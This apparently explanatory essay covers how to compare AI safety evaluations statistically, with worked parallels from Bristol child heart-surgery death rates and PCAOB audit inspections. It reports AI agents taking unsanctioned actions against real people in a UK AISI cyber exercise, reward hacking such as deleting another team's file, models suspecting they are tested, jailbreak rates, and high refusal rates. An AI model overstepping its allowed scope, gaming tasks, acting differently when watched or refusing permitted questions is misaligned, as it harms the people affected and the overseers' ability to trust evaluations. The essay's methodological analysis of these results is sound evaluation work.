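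In OpenAI's tests for hallucination (making up facts), the Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions. o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In Anthropic's tests, which covered behaviour such as sycophancy and cooperation with misuse, o3 and o4-mini did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests.

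The high refusal rate makes the hallucination results hard to reduce to one number. In this invented example, two models each get 100 questions:

| | Refused | Wrong | Right | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 70 | 15 | 15 | 15% | 50% |
| Bold model | 10 | 36 | 54 | 36% | 40% |

The cautious model makes fewer false statements in total, but a larger share of the answers it gives are wrong. Which model hallucinates less depends on whether the rate is calculated over all questions or only those the model answered. A business that needs answers might care most about the number of correct ones.

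Neither company calculated a joint score. Their tests covered different behaviours, so they did not measure the same construct. The companies also did not intend an exact comparison, because each knew its own models better and had more access to them.

An exchange in which both companies ran the same test could correct for this familiarity. Suppose companies A and B each test both models, and a higher score means a safer model:

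| | Tested by A | Tested by B |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | 90 | 78 |
| B's model | 80 | 84 |

Each company finds its own model safer. A puts its model 10 points ahead, and B puts A's model 6 points behind. If d is the true gap and each company's own model gains h points from familiarity, then

d + h = 10 and d − h = −6

so d is 2 and h is 8. A's model is slightly safer, and most of the disagreement comes from familiarity. With only the 90 and the 84, nobody could separate d from h. The calculation assumes that both companies gain equally from familiarity. If A gained 4 points more than B, the estimate of d would be 2 points too favourable to A's model.

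### One evaluator for every model

Another remedy is for one outside evaluator to test every model with the same set-up. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, does this on a large scale. Gray Swan is an AI security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. Its tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, with a separate result for each benchmark. These are some of the results, where lower is better:

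| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The misuse rates give the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets past the safeguards. Reward hacking is cheating to complete an ordinary task. In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

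All the models in a column took the same test, so their results are much easier to compare than the companies' own reports. But each reward-hacking rate is an average over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon would score 8.0% if it cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, or if it cheated in 8% of the runs of every scenario. A business whose work resembles one of those two scenarios would need to know which is true. The uncertainty also depends on how the cheating is distributed. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, for at least 125 runs per model. If cheating were spread evenly, the standard error would be at most about 2.4 points. If it all came from two scenarios, the standard error would be about 5.5 points, because another set of 25 scenarios might include several like them or none.

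The denominator is also easy to misread. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, but the figure is the average share of runs in which it cheated. It cannot be a share of the 25 scenarios, because one scenario would already be 4%. In Gray Swan's November competition, people tried to break models for prizes, and each user message counted as one attempt. The competition's overall rate of 2.8% per attempt is not comparable with the rates in the table, because the misuse benchmarks include attacks that take several messages.

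Coverage is uneven as well. The tracker has results for 54 models on chemical and biological misuse but for only 20 on reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra's report contains 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon's only eight, so averaging each model's available results would compare the two on different tests. Averaging by company would be no better, because Google's results on reward hacking range from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models did worse than closed ones overall.

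A single set-up may also suit some models better than others. Scaffolds affect models differently, so a ranking under one may not hold under another. For coding agents, Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold sufficient for comparing models, but recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. Safety evaluators face the same choice, because a weak scaffold may prevent an agent from doing harm that it could do in a real product.

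Relying on one evaluator also rules out the kind of disagreement that exposed Singapore's bug in the 2024 pilot. If Gray Swan's software misreads a certain kind of answer, it does so for every model, and there is no second score to compare against. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents the kind of outside audit that found the two valid answers out of 1,000. A second evaluator with access to the items could rerun a sample of them without making them public.

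The tracker's independence also has limits. Gray Swan (2026) says in its announcement that it pays for the public tests itself, keeps editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private evaluations to AI laboratories, and it developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, which makes its own models. There is no sign that this partnership has protected NVIDIA's models from bad publicity. Gray Swan named one of them, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest of 24 models to break in the November competition.

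Other evaluators can partly check the tracker, even if they measure something different. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions in July 2026 and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to break each one's safeguards reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, whereas an attacker could break those of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. Readers can't pool dollars with percentages, but they can check whether two evaluators rank the same models in the same order. The average cost across the four models would be of little use for judging the danger, since an attacker can choose the cheapest one to break.

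## Hospital death rates and AI incident counts: sites of unequal size

Two deployments of the same AI agent can be hard to compare even if they count incidents by the same rule, because one may handle a hundred tasks and the other ten thousand. Health statisticians have the same problem when comparing hospitals. One of their best-known cases is the deaths of children after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the 1980s and 1990s.

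### Bristol and eleven other centres

Stephen Bolsin became a consultant anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in 1988. He told the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry, a public inquiry, that he soon became concerned about how long open-heart operations took and how this affected the children. The inquiry funded a comparison of Bristol's death rates with those of eleven other English centres.

Spiegelhalter (1999), in *An initial synthesis of statistical sources*, made this comparison with two national databases, one from hospital administration and one that surgeons filled in voluntarily. Both had obvious faults, but different people had compiled them and they largely agreed. These figures come from the administrative data for 1991 to March 1995:

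| Operations | Death rate at Bristol | Death rate at the other centres | Excess deaths at Bristol |
|---|---|---|---|
| All open operations | 14% | 7% | 34.3 of 62 |
| Open operations, under 90 days old | 63% | 16% | 13.9 of 19 |
| Arterial switch, under 90 days old | 90% | 10% | 7.8 of 9 |

In an open operation, the surgeon stops the heart and a machine takes over the circulation. Excess deaths are the deaths that occurred minus the number expected at a typical centre doing the same operations on children of the same ages. Bristol had no consistent excess in closed operations, so a single death rate for all its heart surgery would have made the excess in open operations look smaller.

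The death rate for open operations on children under one at centres other than Bristol fell from about 20% in the mid-1980s to about 12% in 1995. Bristol's rate stayed at roughly 25–30% until 1995, when a new surgeon arrived and the rate dropped below the national average.

Missing records could have distorted the comparison. The database had no outcome for 19% of Bristol's open operations on the youngest children, compared with 3% elsewhere, and Spiegelhalter left these operations out. Bristol's death rate of 63% is based on 19 deaths in about 30 operations, so about seven outcomes were missing. If all seven children survived, the rate would still be about 51%, three times the rate at the other centres.

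Spiegelhalter also compared each of the other centres with the rest. One anonymous hospital, Centre 10, had an estimated 22.4 excess deaths out of 35 in open operations on children over one year old. Across all ages, its excess was almost as large as Bristol's. He had no way to check Centre 10's records, so he called this conclusion very tentative. But an analyst who compared only Bristol with the rest would have missed Centre 10 and counted its deaths as part of the normal standard.

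The Bristol inquiry concluded that 30 to 35 children who died at the hospital between 1991 and 1995 would probably have survived elsewhere (Dyer, 2001, *Bristol inquiry condemns hospital's "club culture"*).

### The uncertainty of ranks

The simplest way to present death rates from many hospitals is a league table. In *League tables and their limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) warned against relying on these rankings. Results can differ because of measured risk factors (such as patients' ages), unmeasured risk factors, real differences between institutions, and chance. A league table combines all four, but readers tend to assume it shows only which institutions are better.

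Chance alone can make equally safe hospitals look different in a league table. Suppose 20 hospitals each carry out 100 operations, and the true death rate at every hospital is 5%. We would expect five deaths at each, but there is a 73% chance that the worst-ranked hospital has at least nine, and a 53% chance that the best-ranked has at most one.

Statisticians can calculate an interval for a hospital's rank, and the rank is informative only if that interval is narrow. A computer draws a plausible true death rate for each hospital, given its results, and ranks the hospitals by these rates. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of a hospital's ranks form its interval. Bristol ranked 11th out of 12 for repairs of a defect called tetralogy of Fallot in children over one, but the interval around that rank was wide. For open operations on children under 90 days old, Spiegelhalter found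 that Bristol was virtually certain to be the worst centre.

### How to draw a funnel plot

A funnel plot doesn't rank the sites. It shows whether each site's result is compatible with a common target. Spiegelhalter set out the method in *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2005):

1. Choose a target rate p, such as the average over all sites.
2. Plot each site as a point, with its number of cases n on the horizontal axis and its observed rate on the vertical axis.
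3. Draw an upper and a lower limit at p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n). A z of 1.96 gives 95% limits, and a z of 3.09 gives 99.8% limits.
4. Investigate the sites outside the limits.

The square root is Miller's standard error, with the target rate in place of the observed one. It shrinks as n grows, so the limits are closer together for larger sites, which gives the plot its funnel shape.

In this invented example, the target is 5%:

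| Cases | 95% limits | 99.8% limits | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% to 9.3% | 0% to 11.7% | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.6% to 6.4% | 2.9% to 7.1% | 8.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 4.3% to 5.7% | 5.8% |

A league table would rank the smallest site last, although it is the only one within the limits. Based on these results alone, there is only about a 63% chance that its true rate is higher than that of the site with 1,000 cases.

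A site whose underlying rate equals the target would rarely fall outside the limits. If 200 sites all had that underlying rate, about ten would fall outside the 95% limits by chance, but on average fewer than one would fall outside the 99.8% limits. The plot can't show whether poor care, sicker patients or faulty records put a site outside the limits, or whether the difference matters. The largest site in the example is outside both sets of limits, but its rate is only 0.8 points above the target.

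A result inside the limits is weak evidence that a small site is safe. If the site with 100 cases had a true rate of 9%, almost twice the target, its result would still fall within the 95% limits more than half the time.

The choice of target can also change which sites stand out. In Spiegelhalter's example of three clinics, 110 of 1,000 patients died at the first, 5 of 100 at the second and 1 of 100 at the third. The death rate over all patients is 9.7%, but he puts the rate of an average clinic at about 5%. Using 9.7% as the target largely compares the large clinic with itself, because it has most of the patients. Its 11% rate is then within the 95% limits, and the clinic with one death looks unusually good. With 5% as the target, the large clinic is far above its upper limit of 6.4%, and both small clinics look normal.

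### When sites vary more than chance allows

The basic limits assume that all sites would have the same rate if chance played no part. Hospitals differ in many small ways that analysts cannot fully measure, so a plot with many large hospitals may show most of them outside the limits. Statisticians call this over-dispersion. *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, a guide to plotting software, explains that funnel plots and the usual corrections for over-dispersion both closely resemble methods used in meta-analysis.

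One correction adds the between-unit spread τ to the formula:

p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + τ²)

If τ is 1 percentage point in the example, the 95% limits become 0.3% to 9.7% for the site with 100 cases, 2.6% to 7.4% for 1,000 cases and 3.0% to 7.0% for 10,000 cases. The largest site is now well within the limits. The site with 1,000 cases is still outside the 95% limits, but its rate of 8.0% is inside the 99.8% limits, which now extend to 8.8%. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, from Britain's national assessment of university research, notes that the corrected funnel doesn't narrow indefinitely. For very large sites, p(1 − p)/n is close to zero, and the limits become nearly parallel lines at p ± zτ.

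Another correction multiplies the width of all the limits by the same factor. With a factor of 2, the 95% limits for 10,000 cases would be about 4.1% to 5.9%, so the largest site would again fall inside them. But the limits still narrow as the number of cases grows. At a million cases, they would be less than 0.1 percentage points from the target, and the plot would flag differences too small to matter.

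Correcting for over-dispersion can change which hospitals come under suspicion. The English health service publishes a mortality indicator for its hospital trusts, and Significance's *Stafford Hospital* reports that two ways of setting the indicator's limits gave significantly different numbers of outlying trusts.

Both corrections can make poor care look normal. If half the hospitals in a country are badly run, τ will be large and the limits will be wide enough to include most of them. A single extreme site can also inflate τ enough to fall within the limits, just as a faulty result can distort the z-scores in a proficiency test. Spiegelhalter avoided this by removing Bristol from the data before estimating how much the other hospitals varied.

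### Adjustment for case mix

A hospital that takes the sickest patients will have more deaths than one that doesn't, even if its care is better. To allow for this, an analyst divides patients into risk groups and calculates how many deaths the hospital would have had at the national rate for each group:

expected deaths = Σ (patients in group × national death rate of group)

Suppose the national death rate is 2% for low-risk operations and 20% for high-risk ones. Hospital A does 80 low-risk and 20 high-risk operations, so we would expect 1.6 + 4 = 5.6 deaths. Hospital B does 20 low-risk and 80 high-risk operations, so we would expect 0.4 + 16 = 16.4. If 8 patients die at A and 14 at B, A has the lower death rate, but its deaths are 43% above the expected number, while B's are 15% below. Funnel plots for hospitals often show this ratio of observed to expected deaths instead of the raw rate.

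The adjustment can go wrong if it includes something the hospital influences. Suppose that nationally, 5% of patients without complications die and 30% of those with complications do. Complications occur in 20% of operations, so the overall death rate is 10%. At one hospital, careless surgery causes complications in 60 of 100 operations, and 20 patients die, ten more than expected at the national rate. But if the analyst treats complications as a sign that the patients were sicker, the expected number becomes 40 × 5% + 60 × 30%, or 20 deaths, and the excess disappears.

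This was a risk at Bristol, where records showed more complications and longer stays than elsewhere. Spiegelhalter warned that either could come from worse care or from sicker patients, and that better record-keeping might explain some of the complications. He adjusted only for the type of operation, the child's age and the period. Children under 90 days old made up only 7% of Bristol's open operations, compared with 22% elsewhere, so the hospital may have operated on only the most severe cases in that age group. He still thought the usual patient risk factors were unlikely to explain such a large excess.

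Bristol also performed relatively few operations. In *Mortality and volume of cases in paediatric cardiac surgery*, Spiegelhalter found that hospitals with more open operations on children under one tended to have lower death rates, but that this explained less than a fifth of Bristol's excess mortality. Bolsin argued in a letter with the same title that the result disproved the claim that low numbers were the only cause. Even if they had been, adjusting for volume would have misled parents, because a child faces the same danger whether a hospital's results are poor through lack of practice or for another reason.

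A sensible rule for comparing hospital death rates is to adjust only for what was already fixed when the patient arrived. By the same rule, an evaluator of AI agents can adjust for the difficulty of the assigned task, but not for how many steps the agent took. An agent that persists by unauthorised means may take more steps, so adjusting for steps would hide the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure.

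### Unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven AI models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. UK AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. It published the number of runs for two of the models, and *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) adds the number of affected runs for Anthropic's model.

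| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

Comparing the models requires knowing how many times each was run. If Mythos 5 had been run 100 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 12 times, their 17 and 2 actions would have given the same rate, about 0.17 actions per run.

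Runs are a better unit to count than actions here. UK AISI explains that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent and were not separate incidents. Treating them as 19 independent events would overstate the evidence.

If the ten affected runs had been spread at random over the 122, Mythos 5 would have had nine or more of them about once in 3,000 times. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because later agents used material that an earlier one had left online, so the runs were not fully independent. But chance is still an unlikely explanation for the difference.

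A funnel plot could easily miss it. With the pooled rate of 8.2% as the target, the upper 99.8% limit for 43 runs is 21.1%, and Mythos 5 is just below it. But nine of the ten affected runs behind that target were its own. If the analyst leaves Mythos 5 out, as Spiegelhalter did with Bristol, the target falls to 1 in 79, or 1.3%, and the limit to about 6.5%. (The formula is rough with so few incidents, but 20.9% is far above any reasonable limit.)

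The institute did not publish how many of the remaining 44 runs each of the other five models had. At least one of them must have had eight or fewer. A model with the same true rate as Mythos 5 would complete eight runs without an incident about 15% of the time, but 30 runs less than 0.1% of the time. Without those counts, readers can't conclude that any particular one of the five is safer than Mythos 5.

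Case mix may also have differed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. The prompt was set before the run began, so adjusting for it would be legitimate, but UK AISI does not say how many of each model's runs had the fault. If the fault was more common in Mythos 5's runs, it could account for part of the gap. It can't account for all the incidents, because UK AISI reports that agents also went beyond the intended scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

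### What zero incidents can show

Miller's formula is no use for a site with no incidents, so an evaluator can instead ask how high the true rate could be without making the result very surprising. If each case leads to an incident with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no incidents in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

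Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With no incidents in 100 tasks, the true rate could be as high as 3%. This upper bound falls to 0.3% with 1,000 tasks and 0.03% with 10,000. For the five other models' 44 runs combined, it is about 7%.

Suppose a large deployment has 20 incidents in 10,000 tasks, a rate of 0.2%, and a small one has none in 100. The small deployment may be no safer, because at the same rate it would have no incidents 82% of the time. Its true rate could be 15 times that of the large deployment. It would need about 1,500 tasks without an incident to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 0.2%.

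The usual funnel limits don't work for such rare events. If the target is 0.1%, the upper 95% limit for 100 tasks is 0.72%, so a single incident would put a deployment outside the funnel, even though almost one in ten deployments of this size would have at least one incident at the target rate. Limits from the exact binomial distribution would flag a deployment of this size only if it had at least two incidents. They would miss many dangerous deployments, because one with ten times the target rate has a 74% chance of having fewer than two. Under the exact limits, a deployment needs about 3,700 tasks without an incident before its result falls below the lower limit and counts as unusually good.

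Combining small deployments gives a tighter upper bound on the incident rate, but only for their average. If 30 deployments have no incidents in 100 tasks each, the bound for the average is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. One deployment could still have a rate of 3% if the other 29 had a rate of zero. Partial pooling would not reveal such a deployment either.

The bound also assumes that monitoring catches every incident. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Hospitals in England and Wales must now submit records of children's heart operations, and outsiders validate the data every year, according to *Risk Models for Monitoring Postoperative Complication Rates After Paediatric Cardiac Surgery*. An AI deployment that relies on user reports may have no incidents on record because nobody looked for them.

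The UK institute's follow-up tests show how much a count of zero can depend on the test conditions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight models tested in 100 simulated scenarios, with two to five runs per scenario. Mythos 5 attempted the most serious unsanctioned action in 60% of 500 runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in one of 300 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in none of 300 and GPT-5.5 in none of 500.

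The simple bounds are 1% for Opus 5.5 and 0.6% for GPT-5.5, but the runs repeat the same 100 scenarios. After correcting for repeated attempts with a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to 150 independent runs and the 500 runs to about 167, which raises the bounds to 2.0% and 1.8%. GPT-5.5's additional runs therefore add little information.

A model may still behave differently outside the test, and more runs would not solve this problem. Järviniemi and colleagues found that newer Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, so the researchers could not confidently attribute the lower rates to greater safety. When GPT-5.5 stopped, its stated reasons were mainly practical obstacles, so it might go further where there are fewer.

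## Inspections of financial auditors: one average over strong and weak firms

The Bristol inquiry could judge hospitals by their patients' deaths, but financial auditors are harder to judge by outcomes, because a careless audit does no visible harm if the company's accounts happen to be correct. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), founded under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, therefore inspects the auditors' work. It publishes a report on each firm it inspects and an overall rate of deficient audits, so readers can compare the overall rate with individual firms' results.

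### What counts as a deficient audit

An inspection begins after the firm has signed its opinion on a company's accounts. The inspectors select some of the firm's audits and then parts of each one, such as revenue or inventory. They read the working papers and interview the audit team. If they still see a problem after discussing it with the firm, they describe it in writing, and the firm can respond before the PCAOB decides whether to include the problem in the report.

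PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) explains how the reports sort these problems. Part I.A lists audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. Part I.B covers other breaches of auditing standards, and Part I.C covers possible breaches of the rules that keep auditors independent of their clients. Only audits in Part I.A count towards the published deficiency rate.

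In 2024, inspectors found at least one deficiency of some kind in 76% of the audits they picked at random, but expected only 19% to meet this threshold and appear in Part I.A. A Part I.A finding doesn't mean the accounts are wrong. The firm often does more work afterwards, which may confirm its original opinion or uncover an error that the company must correct.

### Rates from 5% to 58%

The PCAOB's staff published the 2025 results in October 2026. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) states that the board inspected 143 firms and reviewed parts of 780 audits. The table gives Part I.A rates by type of firm. The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, and the six largest US firms also include BDO and Grant Thornton. The other US firms do not belong to any of the big global networks.

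| Firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four, US | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 public clients | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 81% | 76% | 58% |
| All | 46% | 38% | 23% |

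The overall rate for 2025, 23%, is almost three times the Big Four's rate and well under half the rate for the last group of foreign firms. An investor who applied it to a company's auditor would be too pessimistic about Deloitte and far too optimistic about many small firms abroad.

Results for the six largest firms show similar differences. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the number of audits inspected and the deficiency rate at each firm, from which we can calculate any missing counts of deficient audits.

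| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
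| All six | 99 of 287 (34%) | 81 of 312 (26%) | 39 of 312 (13%) |

In 2023, BDO and Grant Thornton accounted for a fifth of the audits inspected at these firms but 40 of the 99 deficient ones. The PCAOB's staff called two firms outliers that had raised the group's rate, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Issues Spotlight on 2023 Inspection Activities* (2024). The staff also wrote that year that the most error-prone firms across the industry were "strongly influencing the aggregate deficiency rate", CFO Dive reported.

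The group rates weight each firm by the number of its audits the PCAOB chose to inspect, not by how much auditing the firm does. The 13% for 2025 is 39 deficient audits divided by 312, whereas the plain average of the six firms' rates is 16.5%. The Big Four audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market, but they accounted for only 256 of the 780 inspected audits, about a third. The deficiency rate at all other firms was about 30%. If the Big Four's rate had a weight of 80% and the others' a weight of 20%, the overall rate would be about 12% instead of 23%. The 12% is closer to what an investor with money spread across the whole market would want to know, while the 23% better reflects the inspectors' workload.

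### Risky audits and random ones

Neither figure is an estimate of the share of all US audits that are deficient, because inspectors focus on where they expect problems. At the firms they visit every year, they chose about three quarters of the audits because of their risk in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The rest were selected at random or by a team that follows emerging problems. Within each audit, inspectors generally concentrate on the most complex areas and on those where firms have repeatedly made mistakes.

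Comparing the random picks with the risk-based ones gives some idea of how much this selection matters. In 2024, the PCAOB expected 37% of the risk-based picks to appear in Part I.A, about twice the 19% for random ones. In 2023, however, the rates were almost equal, at 40% and 39%, so an analyst can't correct the published rates by a fixed factor. The random picks also account for much of the improvement between those years, since their rate halved while the risk-based rate barely changed. Some of that improvement may be chance, because random picks are a small share of the total.

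Inspectors would miss some faults even if they selected audits at random, because they read only parts of each file. The PCAOB warns that an inspection is not designed to find every deficiency in the audits it covers. This partial reading lowers the published rate relative to the true one, while selection by risk probably raises it.

The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, objects in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that inspection results may not be representative of a firm's work or comparable between firms and years. This argument serves the industry's interest, but the figures for random and risk-based picks support it. The results still have some use, because differences in the riskiness of the chosen audits would have to be very large to explain why inspectors faulted 86% of the BDO audits they inspected in 2023 and 18% of the PwC audits.

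### BDO's 34%

BDO's result for 2025 was 10 deficient audits out of 29, or 34.5%. By Miller's formula, the standard error is

√(0.345 × 0.655 / 29) = 0.088

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 52%. It treats the 29 audits as a random draw from BDO's work. Since inspectors chose most of them in other ways, the interval covers chance but not the effect of selection.

The uncertainty is too large to distinguish BDO's 34% from Grant Thornton's 33%. BDO's rate fell by 25.5 points from 2024 to 2025, but the interval for that change runs from about 1 to 50 points, so it barely excludes no improvement. The evidence for BDO's 52-point fall since 2023 is much stronger. Among the Big Four, the 8-point gap between Deloitte and KPMG could easily be due to chance, even with 64 audits at each firm.

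Small firms have far fewer inspected audits. In 2025, the 137 firms outside the top six had 468 in total, or about 3.4 each. Suppose a small US firm has a true deficiency rate of 32%, the average for its group. If inspectors look at two of its audits, there is a 46% chance that both will pass. Its published rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, none of which is close to 32%. The group average is more precise, but it doesn't show which small firms are weak. Partial pooling would help only a little, because with two audits the estimate would depend almost entirely on the group.

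### When the inspected firms change

The PCAOB must inspect a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Most of the small firms in one year's average are therefore absent from the next year's. The average for small US firms fell from 53% to 32%, but the two figures cover largely different sets of firms.

The annual groups can change too. B F Borgers was one of eight mid-sized US firms in the 2023 results. In May 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, permanently barred the firm after finding widespread audit failures and fabricated documents. The failures affected more than 1,500 filings, according to National Law Review's *Red Flags in Amended Annual Reports* (2026). The PCAOB replaced B F Borgers with another firm in the 2024 group.

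Replacing one firm can lower the group's rate of deficient audits even if no firm improves. In an invented example, inspectors review 15 audits at each of eight firms. They find seven deficient audits at each of seven firms and 15 at the eighth, so the group's rate is 64 in 120, or 53%. The next year, a firm with seven deficient audits replaces the eighth, the other firms' results stay the same, and the rate falls to 56 in 120, or 47%. Investors are better off without the bad firm, but a regulator would be wrong to credit the fall to better training. The real group's rate fell only from 53% to 52%, so if B F Borgers was much worse than its replacement, the other seven firms may have deteriorated.

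A firm can also change groups by crossing the line of 100 clients. Suppose a firm with a deficiency rate of 25% grows from the small US group, which averages 32%, into the mid-sized group, which averages 18%. Both group rates rise, because 25% is below the small firms' average and above the mid-sized firms' average.

The overall rate also depends on how many audits come from each group. If inspectors in 2025 had reviewed 50 fewer audits at the foreign firms with a 58% rate and 50 more at the Big Four, the overall rate would have been about 20% instead of 23%. A change in the mix can't explain most of the actual fall from 38% in 2024, because the six largest firms made up about 40% of the inspected audits in both years, and the rate fell by half among them and from roughly 46% to 30% among the rest. An analyst could measure the remaining effect of the mix by recalculating the 2025 rate with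 the 2024 proportions.

### What publication by firm has achieved

The PCAOB is the only US regulator with inspection powers that must by law publish a report on every inspection of a public-company auditor, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The blog credits pressure from inspections with substantial improvement over the past two decades. The PCAOB lists faster and fuller publication among its efforts to raise quality. Firms pay attention to their results. EY advertised its 5% in its quality report, as Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won't Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* noted. EY also told Ho and Flook that it had spent $1 billion on technology and talent to improve its audits.

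The effect of publication is hard to separate from other causes. The PCAOB's staff attributed the improvement in 2024 partly to more work in person, better training and closer supervision, which firms might also have introduced after private criticism. There is also no comparison group of inspected firms whose results stayed secret. While the PCAOB was publishing reports on all of the Big Four, their rate still worsened from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

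Part II of every report, which criticises the firm's quality control (the systems that should keep all its audits up to standard), is confidential at first. The PCAOB can publish these criticisms only if the firm fails to fix the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. In 2024, the board decided whether firms had done so for 101 reports and found that about 34% of the firms had left at least one problem unresolved. In March 2026, the board released further parts of an earlier report for this reason (PCAOB, 2026).

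The arrangement gives firms a reason to fix their systems as well as to defend their reputation. But investors may spend a year relying on a firm whose systems the regulator already considers defective.

### Better audits or gentler inspectors?

The sharp fall in 2025 has renewed doubts about the regulator. CLS Blue Sky Blog estimates a 1 in 6,000 probability that chance explains EY's drop from 28% to 5%. If the Big Four's earlier trend had continued, their combined rate would have been 14% to 17%, not 8%. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget.

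The blog suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings. Firms can challenge a draft report before the board and then ask the SEC for a review. The blog's evidence is that all four reports were dated the same day in 2025, but in 2026 the dates were spread over nine weeks, with EY's last. This evidence is thin, and the blog calls its explanation speculative. Outsiders can't check this explanation because the law keeps drafts and challenges secret.

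The results for other firms are evidence against special treatment for the Big Four. The rate for mid-sized US firms fell even further, from 52% to 18%, although these firms have much less political influence. More lenient inspections of all US firms would explain both falls, but so would better audits. The PCAOB's rate for foreign members of global networks rose slightly, while its rate for other foreign firms fell from 76% to 58%. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international survey of audit regulators found a small increase in 2025. Those regulators inspect different audits by their own methods, so the contrast is weak evidence about American inspectors.

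PCAOB chairman Demetrios Logothetis said the board was still trying to identify what had produced the results, according to Jha. The board could usefully have its current inspectors regrade a sample of files from 2024 without seeing the original findings. If they found far fewer deficiencies in the same files, the standard had changed. This is the same remedy as giving every AI auditor a common system to test, except that it compares inspectors from two different years instead of two auditors.

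Deficiency rates may soon become harder to compare over time. Logothetis wants firms' own risk assessments to guide which audits are inspected, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that Logothetis also plans to put less emphasis on individual files and more on firms' quality control. If the deficiency rate changes after that, the cause could be the audits, the inspectors or the new way of selecting files.

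### What carries over to AI auditors

An inspector of AI auditors could copy several of these practices. For each named auditor, it could publish how many audits it inspected and how many were deficient, so that readers could calculate an interval for the deficiency rate. It could choose some audits at random and report them separately, to show how much selecting risky audits distorts the rate. The PCAOB's distinction between an unsupported opinion and wrong accounts also applies, because an auditor can approve a safe AI model after hardly testing it.

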